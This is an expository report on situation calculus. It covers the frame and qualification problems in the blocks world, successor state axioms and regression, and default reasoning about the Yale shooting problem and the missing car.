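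Occurrence axioms provide the situations in between, but in their simple form they can't leave the outcome open. Once the switch closes, the lamp and the relay are both due to go on in the same situation, and Next can't equal two different results. McCarthy sketched a solution for such cases: both events lead to a single next situation that has the effects of both. In this circuit, the lamp would then always go on for a moment, and the detector would always detect it. Allowing either outcome would require axioms that leave open which of the two events comes first.

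## Which changes matter when blocks are moved and painted

Two frame axioms were enough for the buzzer, which has only two parts. Larger theories need far more. The usual example is a robot that moves and paints toy blocks. Move(x, y) puts block x on y, where y is another block or the table. Paint(x, c) gives x the colour c. The fluents are On(x, y) and Color(x, c), and every block has exactly one colour. A block is clear when no block is on it. The robot can move x onto y if x is clear and y is the table or another clear block.

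In S0, blocks A, B and C stand side by side on the table, and A is blue. The robot moves A onto B and then paints C red. A person sees at once that A is now on B and still blue, and that painting C affected neither fact. A program needs axioms to reach the same conclusions, and a further test to identify which changes it could have ignored.

### The frame problem

Effect axioms alone don't prove what stays the same after an action. In *Reasoning about Action and the Frame Problem*, Lespérance shows this with a plan to build a tower of three blocks by moving B2 onto B3 and then B1 onto B2. The effect axioms prove that B2 is on B3 after the first move. They don't prove that B1 is still on the table then, though nobody has moved it, or that B2 is still on B3 after the second move.

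McCarthy and Hayes ran into the difficulty in 1969 when they tried to prove that someone who looks up a telephone number and dials it gets into conversation. The proof failed until they added the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking something up in the phone book. Hayes later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, that there ought to be a concise way to state what an action changes without listing everything it doesn't change, "yet there doesn't seem to be any other way to do it".

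McCarthy (1983), in *The Blocks World in Situation Calculus*, wrote the list out in full. With s′ short for Result(Move(x, y), s), his axiom for moving is that if x and y are both clear in s, then

Holds(On(x, y), s′)

∧ ∀u ∀v [u ≠ x → (Holds(On(u, v), s′) ↔ Holds(On(u, v), s))]

∧ ∀u ∀c [Holds(Color(u, c), s′) ↔ Holds(Color(u, c), s)]

Only the first line describes an effect. The second specifies that every other block stays where it was, and the third that all the colours stay the same. Adding a fluent for weight requires one more line in this axiom and one more in the axiom for painting.

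Even a theory this small is easy to get wrong. McCarthy's axiom requires both the block being moved and its destination to be clear, but the plan in his worked example begins by moving X2 while X1 is standing on it. The axiom also never predicts that a block will end up on a table where other blocks are standing, because that table isn't clear. His 2002 paper makes an exception for the table.

Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, estimates that A actions and F fluents require about 2 · A · F frame axioms in the worst case. Each action-fluent pair needs one axiom for when the fluent stays true and another for when it stays false. With 100 actions and 100 fluents, that makes 20,000 axioms. McCarthy and Hayes had estimated one condition per pair, or 10,000 here, because a single ↔ can cover both cases. On either count, nearly all of the theory would be about what actions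 leave unchanged.

Lespérance distinguishes the *representational* frame problem, which is how to write down concisely which facts persist after an action, from the *inferential* frame problem, which is how to compute them efficiently. He considers the first solved for deterministic actions and the second most likely unsolvable in general.

### Listing only what an event affects

When a program assigns a new value to one variable, the others keep theirs without a separate axiom for each. McCarthy tried this approach in his 1983 note by treating the location of x as a variable, so that moving x onto y assigns the value y to that variable. Two general laws then replace all the frame axioms: the assigned variable has its new value, and every other variable keeps its old one.

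In 2002 he used a predicate instead. Changes(e, f, s) means that event e affects fluent f in situation s, and one general frame axiom covers every fluent that e doesn't affect:

¬Changes(e, f, s) → [Holds(f, Result(e, s)) ↔ Holds(f, s)]

For the blocks, his list of what the events do affect comes to three lines:

Changes(Paint(x, c), Color(x, c′), s)

Changes(Move(x, y), On(x, y), s)

Holds(On(x, z), s) → Changes(Move(x, y), On(x, z), s)

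Painting a block affects its colour. Moving it affects whether it is on its old support and whether it is on its new one. Adding another action requires writing Changes axioms for that action, but the axioms for painting and moving stay the same.

The predicate Changes can be true even when the action changes nothing. For example, Changes(Paint(A, Blue), Color(A, Blue), s) is true even if A is already blue. The frame axiom then doesn't apply, and the effect axiom for painting determines A's colour.

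To prove that A stays blue when the robot moves it, we need ¬Changes(Move(A, B), Color(A, Blue), s), but the three lines don't imply this or any other negated Changes statement. Writing out all the negated statements would bring back the long list, so McCarthy instead assumed that Changes is false wherever the axioms don't force it to be true. The section on the loaded gun covers this default.

### A successor state axiom for On

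Reiter's solution needs no default when a program uses it, because the author of the theory makes the assumption once, while writing it. A successor state axiom gives the exact conditions under which one fluent holds after any action. For On it is

Holds(On(x, y), Result(a, s)) ↔ a = Move(x, y) ∨ [Holds(On(x, y), s) ∧ ¬∃z a = Move(x, z)]

The left side of the axiom means that x is on y after action a. The right side gives two ways this can happen. Either a moved x onto y, or x was already on y and a didn't move x anywhere. The ↔ rules out any third way. Because the axiom applies to every action a, it implies that painting, opening a door and electing a prime minister all leave x where it is, without having to mention them.

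To derive the frame axioms, Soutchanski first combines all the effect axioms for a fluent into two, one listing every way to make it true and the other every way to make it false. He then assumes that these lists are complete. If x was not on y and now is, the action must have been Move(x, y), and if x was on y and now isn't, the action must have moved x. The frame axioms follow from this assumption by ordinary logic.

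The axiom for colour has the same shape:

Holds(Color(x, c), Result(a, s)) ↔ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ [Holds(Color(x, c), s) ∧ ¬∃c′ a = Paint(x, c′)]

Actions, like fluents, need *unique names axioms*, which ensure that different terms name different things. Under these axioms, no painting action is a moving action, and Move(x, y) = Move(x′, y′) only if x = x′ and y = y′.

The theory now has one axiom for each fluent and one precondition axiom for each action. With 100 fluents and 100 actions, that makes 200 axioms instead of 20,000. Soutchanski leaves the unique names axioms out of this count. The theory needs one for each pair of actions, or 4,950 for 100 actions, so they outnumber all the other axioms, but a program can generate them.

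The short theory depends on an assumption of completeness. If the robot learns to topple towers, someone has to add toppling to the axiom for On, whereas with Changes a new sentence would be enough. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *KR & R*, list as a limitation that the basic calculus includes only known actions and no hidden external events. If a cat knocks A off B and the theory doesn't include that event, the axiom still implies that A is on B. Glue causes a similar error. When B is stuck to A and the robot moves A, B moves too, but the axiom implies that B is still where it was. Soutchanski therefore says that Reiter solved the frame problem "sometimes", for simple deterministic actions performed one at a time, with every indirect effect already written into the effect axioms.

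### Tracing two questions back to the start

A successor state axiom relates what holds after an action to what holds before it, so we can use it to work backwards. *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) defines the *regression* of a formula through an action as a formula that holds before the action if and only if the original holds after it. To compute it, we replace each fluent about Result(a, s) with the right side of its successor state axiom, and repeat until S0 is the only situation left.

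Let S1 be Result(Move(A, B), S0) and S2 be Result(Paint(C, Red), S1). The first question is whether A is on B in S2.

1. Holds(On(A, B), S2). This is the question.
2. Paint(C, Red) = Move(A, B) ∨ [Holds(On(A, B), S1) ∧ ¬∃z Paint(C, Red) = Move(A, z)], by the axiom for On.
3. Holds(On(A, B), S1), because no painting is a moving.
4. Move(A, B) = Move(A, B) ∨ [Holds(On(A, B), S0) ∧ ¬∃z Move(A, B) = Move(A, z)], by the same axiom.
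5. True, because the first alternative in line 4 is an identity.

The second question is whether A is still blue.

1. Holds(Color(A, Blue), S2). This is the question.
2. Paint(C, Red) = Paint(A, Blue) ∨ [Holds(Color(A, Blue), S1) ∧ ¬∃c Paint(C, Red) = Paint(A, c)], by the axiom for Color.
3. Holds(Color(A, Blue), S1), because A and C are different blocks.
4. Move(A, B) = Paint(A, Blue) ∨ [Holds(Color(A, Blue), S0) ∧ ¬∃c Move(A, B) = Paint(A, c)], by the same axiom.
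5. Holds(Color(A, Blue), S0), because no moving is a painting.

So A is blue at the end exactly if it was blue at the start. The result doesn't depend on where A stood or what colour the other blocks were. By the *regression theorem*, which Fiora Pirri and Reiter proved in 1999, a sentence about the later situation follows from the whole theory if and only if its regression follows from the initial facts and the unique names axioms.

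The first answer looks too good, since it depends on no initial fluent at all. If C had been standing on B, the robot could not have put A there. The axiom for On describes what would hold after the move and doesn't check whether the move is possible. That is the job of the precondition axiom, which one regresses as well:

Poss(Move(x, y), s) ↔ Holds(Clear(x), s) ∧ [Holds(Clear(y), s) ∨ y = Table] ∧ x ≠ y

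In McCarthy's 1983 note, painting is always possible, so the whole plan requires only that A and B are different blocks and are both clear in S0.

It is easy to forget this second regression. One of Soutchanski's examples is a database of student records. He asks whether, after three transactions, some student is enrolled in course C200 but not in C100 and has a grade of at least 50 in C200. The first transaction changes Bill's grade in C100, and it correctly drops out of the regressed question because the question is about grades in C200. The third transaction drops Bill from C100. But the example's initial facts list all of Bill's courses, and C100 isn't among them, so the regressed question gives a correct answer about a sequence of transactions that can't be carried out.

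Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues distinguish two ways to reason backwards from a goal through an action whose outcome is uncertain. *Weak* regression finds the states from which the action might achieve the goal, and *strong* regression finds those from which it must. If a robot sometimes drops a block, weak regression includes the states in which A and B are clear, but strong regression excludes them. The two give the same result for deterministic actions that are always possible.

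### A definition of material change

Regression makes it possible to say exactly when a new situation is a different context for a given statement. The field has no standard term for this, so this report uses *material change* as a working term and builds its own definition from Holds and regression.

Let φ be a statement about a single situation. A change from situation s to situation s′ is *material to the statement* φ if φ is true in one and false in the other.

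A proof about s combines general axioms, which are true in every situation, with premises about s in particular. A change from s to s′ is *material to the proof* if it makes at least one of those premises false.

By the first definition, painting C red is material to "C is red", provided that C had another colour before, but not to "A is blue". Painting A blue a second time isn't material to any statement about colours, although Changes is true of it. Materiality and Changes differ even more for compound statements. McCarthy suggested that whatever affects p or affects q should count as affecting "p and q", but he ran into difficulties with arbitrarily complex combinations and confined himself to elementary fluents. If the robot moves A from B to C, it affects both On(A, B) and On(A, C), yet "A is on B or on C" is true before and after the move. Because the first definition depends only on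 the truth value, it correctly treats the move as not material to that statement, without needing a special rule.

If a change is not material to a proof, all the premises are still true in s′, so the same proof works there and its conclusion is true. A change that makes a proved statement false is therefore material to every proof of that statement. But a change can be material to a proof without making its conclusion false. Suppose C is red, from which we conclude that some block is red. If somebody then paints A red and C green, the premise becomes false, but the conclusion is still true because A is red. A material change is therefore a reason to recheck the conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

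A regressed question does better than a list of premises, because it is equivalent to the answer and not merely sufficient for it. Suppose somebody interferes with the blocks before the robot begins. The plan can be carried out and will put A on B if A and B are clear. A would still be blue after it if A is blue now. Each kind of interference can be checked against these two conditions:

| Before the robot starts, somebody | "The plan will put A on B" | "A would still be blue" |
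|---|---|---|
| paints B yellow | not material | not material |
| paints A green | not material | material |
| puts C on B | material | not material |
| puts A on C | not material | not material |

No fluent in the table is important or unimportant in itself. A's colour matters to one prediction and not to the other.

### Relevant discrepancies and causes

The nearest established equivalent of a change that is material to a proof comes from robots that check their plans while carrying them out. The world often differs from what the plan predicted, and the robot has to decide whether the difference is relevant. Fritz and McIlraith trace the usual method to PLANEX, a 1972 system. The planner labels each step with the goal and all the remaining preconditions, regressed through the rest of the plan.

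Suppose the goal is that A is on B and C is red. The condition for the step that moves A onto B is that both blocks are clear, and the condition for the later step that paints C is that A is on B. At each point the robot finds the latest step whose condition is true and continues from there. If A is already on B because someone else put it there, the robot skips the move and paints C. If A is knocked back onto the table after the move, the painting condition becomes false but the moving condition is true again, so the robot repeats the move. If no condition is true, it needs a new plan. Fritz and McIlraith proved that this procedure continues from a step exactly when the rest of the plan from that step is still valid and no later starting point would work.

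A plan can also remain valid but no longer be the best one. Fritz and McIlraith had worked with football-playing robots, which typically observe the field ten times a second and don't have time to plan afresh after each observation. Their method therefore stores the regressed costs of the alternatives as well. In simulated failures, it was about a hundred times faster on average than replanning. Its test is sufficient but not necessary for the old plan to be optimal, so a robot may replan when it doesn't need to.

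The closest equivalent to studying changes that are material to a statement is the study of *actual causes*, the actions in a history that brought about an outcome. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* defines the primary cause of an effect as the action that turned it from false to true, provided no later action made it false again. This is narrower than material change. If the robot paints a blue block red, then blue, then red again, all three actions are material to "the block is red", but only the last is the primary cause.

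An action can also contribute to an effect without changing its truth value. Suppose C is on B, and the robot moves C to the table and then A onto B. "A is on B" is still false after the first move, but the second move would have been impossible without it. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019) describes how regression through a single action captures such earlier steps. One finds the action that achieved the effect, works out what had to be true just before it, and then finds the action that achieved that.

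Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, start instead from the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. The simplest form of this test conflicts with the one above when somebody paints a blue block red twice. The first coat changed the colour, but the block would have ended up red without it. Liu and Belle compare their account with the earlier one and note that effects containing "or" are known to cause trouble. When outcomes are uncertain, *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) considers each possible execution of a scenario and checks whether the action was a cause in it.

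A cruder test uses only vocabulary. *Progression of Decomposed Local-Effect Action Theories* studies initial theories that split into parts with few or no symbols in common. When the parts are suitably independent, a program can answer a question about colours from the part about colours alone, without using information about where the blocks are. But a single action can destroy such a split. Suppose A is blue, nobody knows whether it is on B, and a machine sprays red paint on whatever is on B. Afterwards A is red if and only if it is on B, so its colour now depends on its position.

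### A buzzer with a clock

The buzzer from the previous section goes through four combinations of switch and relay and then starts again. McCarthy imagined adding a clock that every event advances by one:

Value(Clock, Result(e, s)) = Value(Clock, s) + 1

If the clock reads 0 in S0, it reads 4 in S4, and no two of the buzzer's situations are exactly alike. McCarthy still wanted to say that the buzzer oscillates, and suggested that a system oscillates with respect to certain fluents.

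The definition of material change gives the same result. Between S0 and S4 the clock changes, but the switch and relay return to their original states. The change is material to "the clock reads 0" but not to any statement about the switch and relay alone. It is also not material to the proof that the switch goes on next, because the proof's only premises about the situation are that the switch and relay are off. The switch therefore goes on after S4, as it did after S0, and the cycle continues.

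However, a repetition guarantees further repetition only if the chosen fluents include all those on which the next events depend. The switch alone is not enough. It is off in both S0 and S3, so the change between them isn't material to any statement about whether the switch is on. But the switch goes on next in S0, whereas the relay goes off next in S3 because it was on.

The clock matters if the battery lasts for only 1,000 events, because each occurrence axiom then has the further condition that the clock reads less than 1,000. The switch and relay are both off in S996 and S1000, but in S1000 the clock makes this condition false, so no event occurs and the buzzing stops.

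### Conditions that nobody listed

The test for a proof covers only the premises in the proof, and no one can write down every condition an action depends on. A block may be too heavy to lift, or somebody may have glued it to the table. The *qualification problem* is how to reason about whether an action will succeed when so many unusual conditions could stop it. After the telephone example, McCarthy and Hayes listed seven ways the call might fail, such as a page torn out of the directory or a phone system out of order, and remarked that one can think of as many more as one likes.

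Reiter's approach, in Soutchanski's description, ignores all the minor qualifications and assumes that the listed preconditions are complete. McCarthy wanted to be able to add them one at a time. Prevents(p, e, s) means that fluent p, if it holds in s, stops event e from having its normal effect. His 2002 effect axiom for moving is then, in part,

¬∃p [Prevents(p, Move(x, y), s) ∧ Holds(p, s)] → Holds(On(x, y), Result(Move(x, y), s))

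If nothing that holds in s prevents the move, x ends up on y. Two further axioms give the ordinary obstacles, a block on top of x and a block on the destination:

Prevents(On(z, x), Move(x, y), s)

y ≠ Table → Prevents(On(z, y), Move(x, y), s)

Somebody who later learns that the robot can be too weak to lift blocks adds one more sentence:

Holds(Weak, s) → Prevents(Weak, Move(x, y), s)

The robot's loss of strength now matters to the proof that A will be on B, because one of the proof's premises is "nothing prevents the move". Until someone writes that sentence into the theory, none of the theory's proofs depend on the robot's strength, however weak the robot becomes. McCarthy's method treats Weak as false unless someone has asserted it.

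The corresponding addition to Reiter's precondition axiom goes wrong. Suppose somebody leaves that axiom as it is and adds that a weak robot can't move anything:

Holds(Weak, s) → ¬Poss(Move(x, y), s)

In S0, A and B are clear, so the old axiom makes the move possible. The new sentence then implies that the robot isn't weak, so the robot's strength follows from the arrangement of the blocks. Avoiding this requires rewriting the precondition axiom.

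An axiom that uses Prevents keeps us from using the effect axiom to predict that a blocked move will succeed, but it doesn't establish that the move fails. McCarthy pointed this out about a similar predicate in his 1983 note. If the robot tries to put A on B while C is already there, the axioms leave open where A ends up. They still imply that A is blue, if we assume that moving doesn't affect colours.

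### Differences the theory has no words for

A theory also can't represent a change if it has no fluent for that change. McCarthy called real situations *rich* because they have more detail than anyone can specify. He called the situations in a small theory *poor*. For example, a robot's theory may include the fact that A is on B but not where on B it stands. McCarthy supposed a mapping, Observe, from rich situations to poor ones. The robot observes the world to get a poor situation, uses its theory to work out which action would help, and then carries out the real action, Execute(a).

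He left the exact relation between the two kinds of situation to later work. One natural requirement is that acting and then observing should give the same result as observing and then predicting:

Observe(Result(Execute(a), s)) = Result(a, Observe(s))

Suppose block A rests on the middle of block B in the rich situation s, and on the very edge of B in s′. The theory has no fluent for this difference, so Observe(s) = Observe(s′), and the change from one situation to the other is not material to any statement the theory can express. If the robot then puts C on A, the tower stands in s but falls in s′. The left sides of the equation differ while the right sides are the same, so the theory's prediction is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

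Someone who notices such failures can either accept that putting C on A has an uncertain outcome or add a fluent for A's position on B. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give an everyday example of this choice. Most people see turning off a computer as an action that sometimes fails. An expert, who knows when the machine will stay on, can describe the same action as deterministic, with different effects in different conditions.

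McCarthy compared the choice of fluents to the choice of coordinates. In thermodynamics, one can take pressure and volume as the independent variables and treat the other variables as functions of them. Similarly, one can give a block's location as the thing it rests on or as the point of the plane it stands above. If someone moves block A an inch along the table, its location stays the same under the first choice but changes under the second.

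Events also have hidden detail. In *Modifications to the situation calculus* (1983), another of McCarthy's notes, the same event can be both painting a block a certain colour and painting it with a particular paint. A theory that mentions only colours can't distinguish two tins of the same red.

The note's example of a poor theory is the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, in which three of each must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A state is described by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank. That allows 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, few enough for a program to search them all. A leak in the boat changes none of these numbers, so the program would still produce the same crossings.

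## Assuming nothing else changed, with a loaded gun and a stolen car

McCarthy had to assume that moving block A doesn't affect its colour. Such an assumption is a *default*, a conclusion that one draws unless there is evidence against it and gives up if such evidence turns up. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of a person who typically meets an adviser on Thursdays. The person can't prove that next Thursday will be typical, but expects a meeting unless there is some sign to the contrary. If they hear that the adviser will be out of town all week, they stop expecting it.

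In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added, because the original proof still holds. This property is called *monotonicity*. For example, if there is a meeting every Thursday without exception, it follows that there will be one next Thursday. Adding the premise that there will be none next Thursday makes the premises contradictory, but the conclusion still follows. In a *nonmonotonic* logic, a conclusion may no longer follow after a premise is added.

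McCarthy's nonmonotonic method is *circumscription*, which assumes that a chosen predicate is true only where the axioms require it to be. Its exact definition uses *models*, which are interpretations in which all the axioms are true. A model is *minimal* if no other model makes the predicate true in only a proper subset of the same cases. A sentence follows by circumscription if it is true in every minimal model. The models being compared may differ in which fluents hold.

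In the blocks example, we can conclude that A stays blue by circumscribing Changes. That conclusion no longer follows if somebody adds that the robot's gripper stains whatever it lifts, written Changes(Move(x, y), Color(x, c), s). McCarthy also circumscribed Occurs and Prevents.

### The gun that unloads itself

In his earlier proposal, McCarthy circumscribed a predicate Ab, for "abnormal", over all situations at once. Ab(e, f, s) means that event e is abnormal for fluent f in situation s, and it does the job that Changes does later. Hanks and McDermott tested the proposal on a story that became known as the *Yale shooting problem*, after their university. Someone, whom later writers call Fred, is alive. A gun is loaded, a while passes, and then somebody shoots Fred with the gun. The axioms are:

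1. Holds(Alive, S0)
2. Holds(Loaded, Result(Load, s))
3. Holds(Loaded, s) → Ab(Shoot, Alive, s) ∧ ¬Holds(Alive, Result(Shoot, s))
4. Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(e, f, s) → Holds(f, Result(e, s))

Hanks and McDermott used a separate fluent, Dead, in the third axiom. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues use ¬Alive instead, which avoids having to add that nobody is both alive and dead. The fourth axiom is the default that a fluent that holds before an event still holds after it, unless the event is abnormal for that fluent.

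Let S1 be Result(Load, S0), S2 be Result(Wait, S1) and S3 be Result(Shoot, S2). Without circumscription, the axioms prove that Fred is alive in S0 and the gun is loaded in S1, but not whether either fact lasts. Circumscribing Ab ought to give the rest. But there are two minimal models:

| | Expected model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| S1, after loading | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded |
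| S3, after shooting | not alive | alive |
| The only abnormality | Ab(Shoot, Alive, S2) | Ab(Wait, Loaded, S1) |

In the unwanted model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. No axiom gives waiting this effect, but circumscription can't exclude the model. The gun is loaded in S1. If it is still loaded in S2, axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal for Alive. If it isn't, axiom 4 makes the wait abnormal for Loaded. So every model contains at least one of these two abnormalities, and each model in the table contains exactly one. Neither model's set of abnormalities is a subset of the other's, so minimizing abnormality doesn't favor either model.

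Circumscription entails only what is true in both models. It follows that Fred is alive in S1 and S2 and that the gun is loaded in S1, but circumscription does not determine whether Fred survives the shot.

Counting the abnormalities doesn't help, since each history has one. If firing also empties the gun, counting favors the unwanted history, which has one change while the expected history has two. *Causality, Modality and Explanation* (2008) also notes that the problem remains whether one counts changes or compares sets of them.

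Hanks and McDermott traced the two models to the order of the assumptions. Someone who follows the story from the start first assumes that waiting is normal, finds the gun still loaded, and concludes that Fred dies. Someone who starts at the end first assumes that the shot is normal for Alive. By the contrapositive of axiom 3, the gun wasn't loaded in S2, so the wait must have been abnormal. Circumscription does not favour the first order. The same thing happens in Reiter's default logic and in a nonmonotonic logic of McDermott's, so switching to either one does not solve the problem. McCarthy later acknowledged that his solution to the frame problem was incorrect.

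### Preferring late change

Hanks and McDermott proposed preferring the models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which they called *chronologically minimal*, a term they took from Yoav Shoham. In *Chronological ignorance* (1988), Shoham presents one logic that minimizes in order of time and another, chronological ignorance, that minimizes what is known at each time rather than what is true. Several people came up with chronological minimization at around the same time, and participants in a workshop on Bell's *Chronological Minimization and Explanation* (1998) urged readers to distinguish it from chronological ignorance.

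Kautz formalizes the preference for late change in *The Logic of Persistence* (1986). Model M1 is at least as good as model M2 if, for every change in M1, M2 either contains the same change or contains an earlier one that M1 lacks. Let M1 be the expected model of the gun story and M2 the unwanted one. M1 is at least as good as M2 because its only change is Fred's death at the shot, and M2 has an earlier change that M1 lacks, the unloading. M2 is not at least as good as M1, because the unloading is not in M1 and M1 has no change before it. The expected model, in which Fred dies, is therefore strictly better.

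Hanks and McDermott objected that if several years passed before the shot, one would no longer assume that the gun was loaded. They also complained that circumscription had originally been attractive because it was a simple, general rule, but here somebody had to work out the right ordering first and then find an axiom to express it.

The preference for late change can also go wrong in prediction, if some initial fact is unknown. Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, describes an example by Erik Sandewall in which the target is a turkey that may or may not be deaf. If it can hear, it hides when the gun is loaded, and the shot then doesn't kill it. One should conclude only that the turkey ends up either deaf and dead or hearing and alive. But hiding would come before death, so preferring late change leads to the conclusion that the turkey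 is deaf, even though there is no evidence for this.

### Minimizing one situation at a time

In his 2002 paper, McCarthy circumscribed Changes separately in each situation. For a given s, one version of the predicate, Changes′, is at least as small as another if

∀e ∀f [Changes′(e, f, s) → Changes(e, f, s)]

There is no quantifier over s, so changes in other situations don't count. McCarthy also held fixed what he had already inferred about s.

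1. In S1, Fred is alive and the gun is loaded.
2. No axiom forces waiting to change anything in S1, so the smallest set of changes is empty. Fred is still alive and the gun still loaded in S2.
3. These facts are now fixed. Because the gun is loaded, shooting must change Alive.
4. Fred is not alive in S3.

The unwanted model includes a change in S1 that avoids one in S2. McCarthy's method rules this model out because step 2 considers only S1 and step 3 can't change step 2's result.

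McCarthy thought his method gave the same conclusions as Shoham's chronological minimization and was easier to compute. He conceded that the person who sets up the problem must know that reasoning forward in time is appropriate. He wrote that it would be better if this followed from the formalized facts.

### Listing every cause of change

Reiter's successor state axioms for the gun story are:

Holds(Loaded, Result(a, s)) ↔ a = Load ∨ [Holds(Loaded, s) ∧ a ≠ Unload]

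Holds(Alive, Result(a, s)) ↔ Holds(Alive, s) ∧ ¬[a = Shoot ∧ Holds(Loaded, s)]

Regression settles whether Fred survives:

1. Holds(Alive, S3). This is the question.
2. Holds(Alive, S2) ∧ ¬Holds(Loaded, S2), by the axiom for Alive.
3. Holds(Alive, S2) ∧ ¬Holds(Loaded, S1), because waiting is neither loading nor unloading.
4. False, because S1 is the result of loading.

The unwanted model doesn't satisfy these axioms, because in it the gun becomes unloaded although nobody unloads it. So we don't have to rank models. But the proof depends on the assumption that unloading is the only way for a loaded gun to become unloaded. If somebody inspects the gun after the wait and finds it empty, adding that fact makes the theory contradictory. The author then has to revise the axiom or admit that something other than waiting happened.

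Schubert also listed causes, but in one direction only. His axiom is that if a gun goes from loaded to unloaded, somebody fired it, unloaded it or spun its chamber. This helps in a variant where the gunman spins the chamber just before he fires. Nobody can tell whether the gun is still loaded after the spin, so the axioms correctly leave open whether the turkey dies. A successor state axiom would have to state exactly when the gun is loaded after a spin.

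One objection is that new kinds of event force one to revise such lists. Schubert replied that ordinary effect axioms are no safer. For example, most versions of this story include an axiom that firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him, with no exception for misfires or bad aim. Schubert thought both kinds of axiom acceptable when they are certain enough for practical purposes.

Defaults turned out to be more viable than the Yale result suggested. In 1980 Reiter proposed a *frame default*, a rule for inferring that a fluent still holds after an event if it held before, provided that this is consistent with everything else one can derive. Lifschitz points out in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that Hanks and McDermott never tested this rule. They instead kept the predicate Ab and replaced circumscription with a default that nothing is abnormal.

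The frame default gives the right answer about the gun if we write the effect of shooting as a one-way rule of inference, from "the gun is loaded" to "Fred is not alive after the shot". We can't use such a rule backwards to infer from Fred's survival that the gun was empty, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. Lifschitz reports that by 2001 programmers had used the frame default in the RCS Advisor, a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre when several parts of its control system had failed. They preferred it to lists of causes because flipping a switch had many indirect effects, which are hard to include in such lists.

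### The missing car

So far the reasoning has been *prediction*, from earlier facts and known events to later facts. *Explanation* is reasoning from a later fact back to what led to it. In Kautz's example, he leaves a car in a parking lot in the morning and later finds it gone.

Let S0 be the morning, S1 noon and S2 the evening, so that S1 = Result(Wait, S0) and S2 = Result(Wait, S1). The owner knows Holds(Parked, S0) and ¬Holds(Parked, S2). If waiting had been normal both times, the car would still be there, so axiom 4 gives

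Ab(Wait, Parked, S0) ∨ Ab(Wait, Parked, S1)

The car disappeared either before or after noon, and the owner has no evidence of which. Circumscribing Ab over all situations at once gives this answer, because each possible time of the theft has its own minimal model. A tie between minimal models spoiled the prediction about Fred, but here it correctly leaves the time of the theft open.

If we prefer late change, however, we must conclude that the thief came in the afternoon. Dividing the day into seconds makes the conclusion sillier, because the thief must then drive off in the last second before the owner looks. Kautz raised this objection to his own method, remarking that somebody could have stolen the car five minutes after he parked it. He thought the remedy was a richer theory of causation. Preferring late change often works for predictions because causes come before their effects, but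 the time someone discovers a theft has no bearing on when it happened.

McCarthy's method has the same fault. Nothing we know about the morning requires a change before noon, so the car is still there in S1. If we include the evening's observation among the axioms, the change must then happen in the afternoon. If we leave it out, we wrongly predict that the car is still there in the evening. McCarthy therefore recommended his method only for reasoning about the future from information about the past. Once the owner knows that the car is missing, he can use the method to predict what happens next.

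*Temporal Projection and Explanation* (Baker and Ginsberg, 1989) turns the shooting into a murder mystery. Fred is alive, somebody fires a gun at him and then waits, and afterwards Fred is dead. People conclude that the gun was loaded. Preferring late changes makes Fred die during the wait, for no reason. Preferring early changes puts his death at the shot, but Baker and Ginsberg point out that it still doesn't follow that the gun was loaded.

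Successor state axioms solve the mystery. Regressing "Fred is alive at the end" through the wait and the shot gives

Holds(Alive, S0) ∧ ¬Holds(Loaded, S0)

Fred is dead at the end, so this is false. He was alive in S0, so the gun was loaded.

The car is harder for these axioms, because what the owner doesn't know is which events took place. Suppose that parking puts the car in the lot and only theft removes it:

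Holds(Parked, Result(a, s)) ↔ a = Park ∨ [Holds(Parked, s) ∧ a ≠ Steal]

If both events of the day were waits, the car must still be there in the evening, so the owner's observation that it is gone contradicts the theory. We must therefore replace the waits with unknown events a₁ and a₂. Regression then proves that a₁ = Steal or a₂ = Steal, and nothing more. Schubert reached the same kind of answer for a car left in a garage on two nights. His axioms prove that the owner lost the car on one of those nights, but not which one.

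Another approach is to use a different form of inference for explanation. Shanahan (1989), in *Prediction Is Deduction but Explanation Is Abduction*, uses deduction for prediction and abduction for explanation. *Abduction* means looking for assumptions that, together with the axioms, would imply the observation. A theft in the morning or a theft in the afternoon would explain the missing car, so abduction gives both explanations, and choosing between them requires further evidence.

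### Whether the car was there at noon

Suppose that in the morning the owner proves something from the premise that the car is parked, and wants to use the proof again at noon. The passage of the morning is material to that proof if the car has gone. The methods differ on whether he may assume at this point that it hasn't:

| Method | "The car was there at noon", before the loss is known | The same statement, once the loss is known |
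|---|---|---|
| Minimizing over all situations at once | follows | left open |
| Preferring late change | follows | follows |
| Minimizing one situation at a time | follows | follows, but McCarthy excludes this use |
| Successor state axioms, if both events are waits | follows | the theory is contradictory |
| Successor state axioms, if the events are unknown | left open | left open |

The last two rows show that "nothing else changed" combines two assumptions. The first, which is built into successor state axioms, is that each event affects only what the axioms list for it. The second is that no events happened besides the ones named. Without the second, the owner can't prove that the car was there at noon even on an ordinary day.

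Schubert thought people usually have good grounds for the second assumption. Someone who stays in a room generally knows what happened there, and someone carrying out a plan can keep others from interfering. In a story, readers expect a narrator who knows that the gunman emptied his gun to mention it.

Schubert showed how much depends on the narrator by adding a sentence to the shooting story, stating that another action either did or did not take place between loading and firing. The sentence is true whatever happened, so it adds no information, yet it leaves a reader unsure that the gun is still loaded. Schubert argued that no reasonable logic could withdraw a conclusion because of a sentence that is always true. He therefore recommended first working out what the narrator has conveyed about which events took place, then writing that down as a premise, and only then asking what follows.

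## Applying a timeless theory of "on" and "above" to each situation

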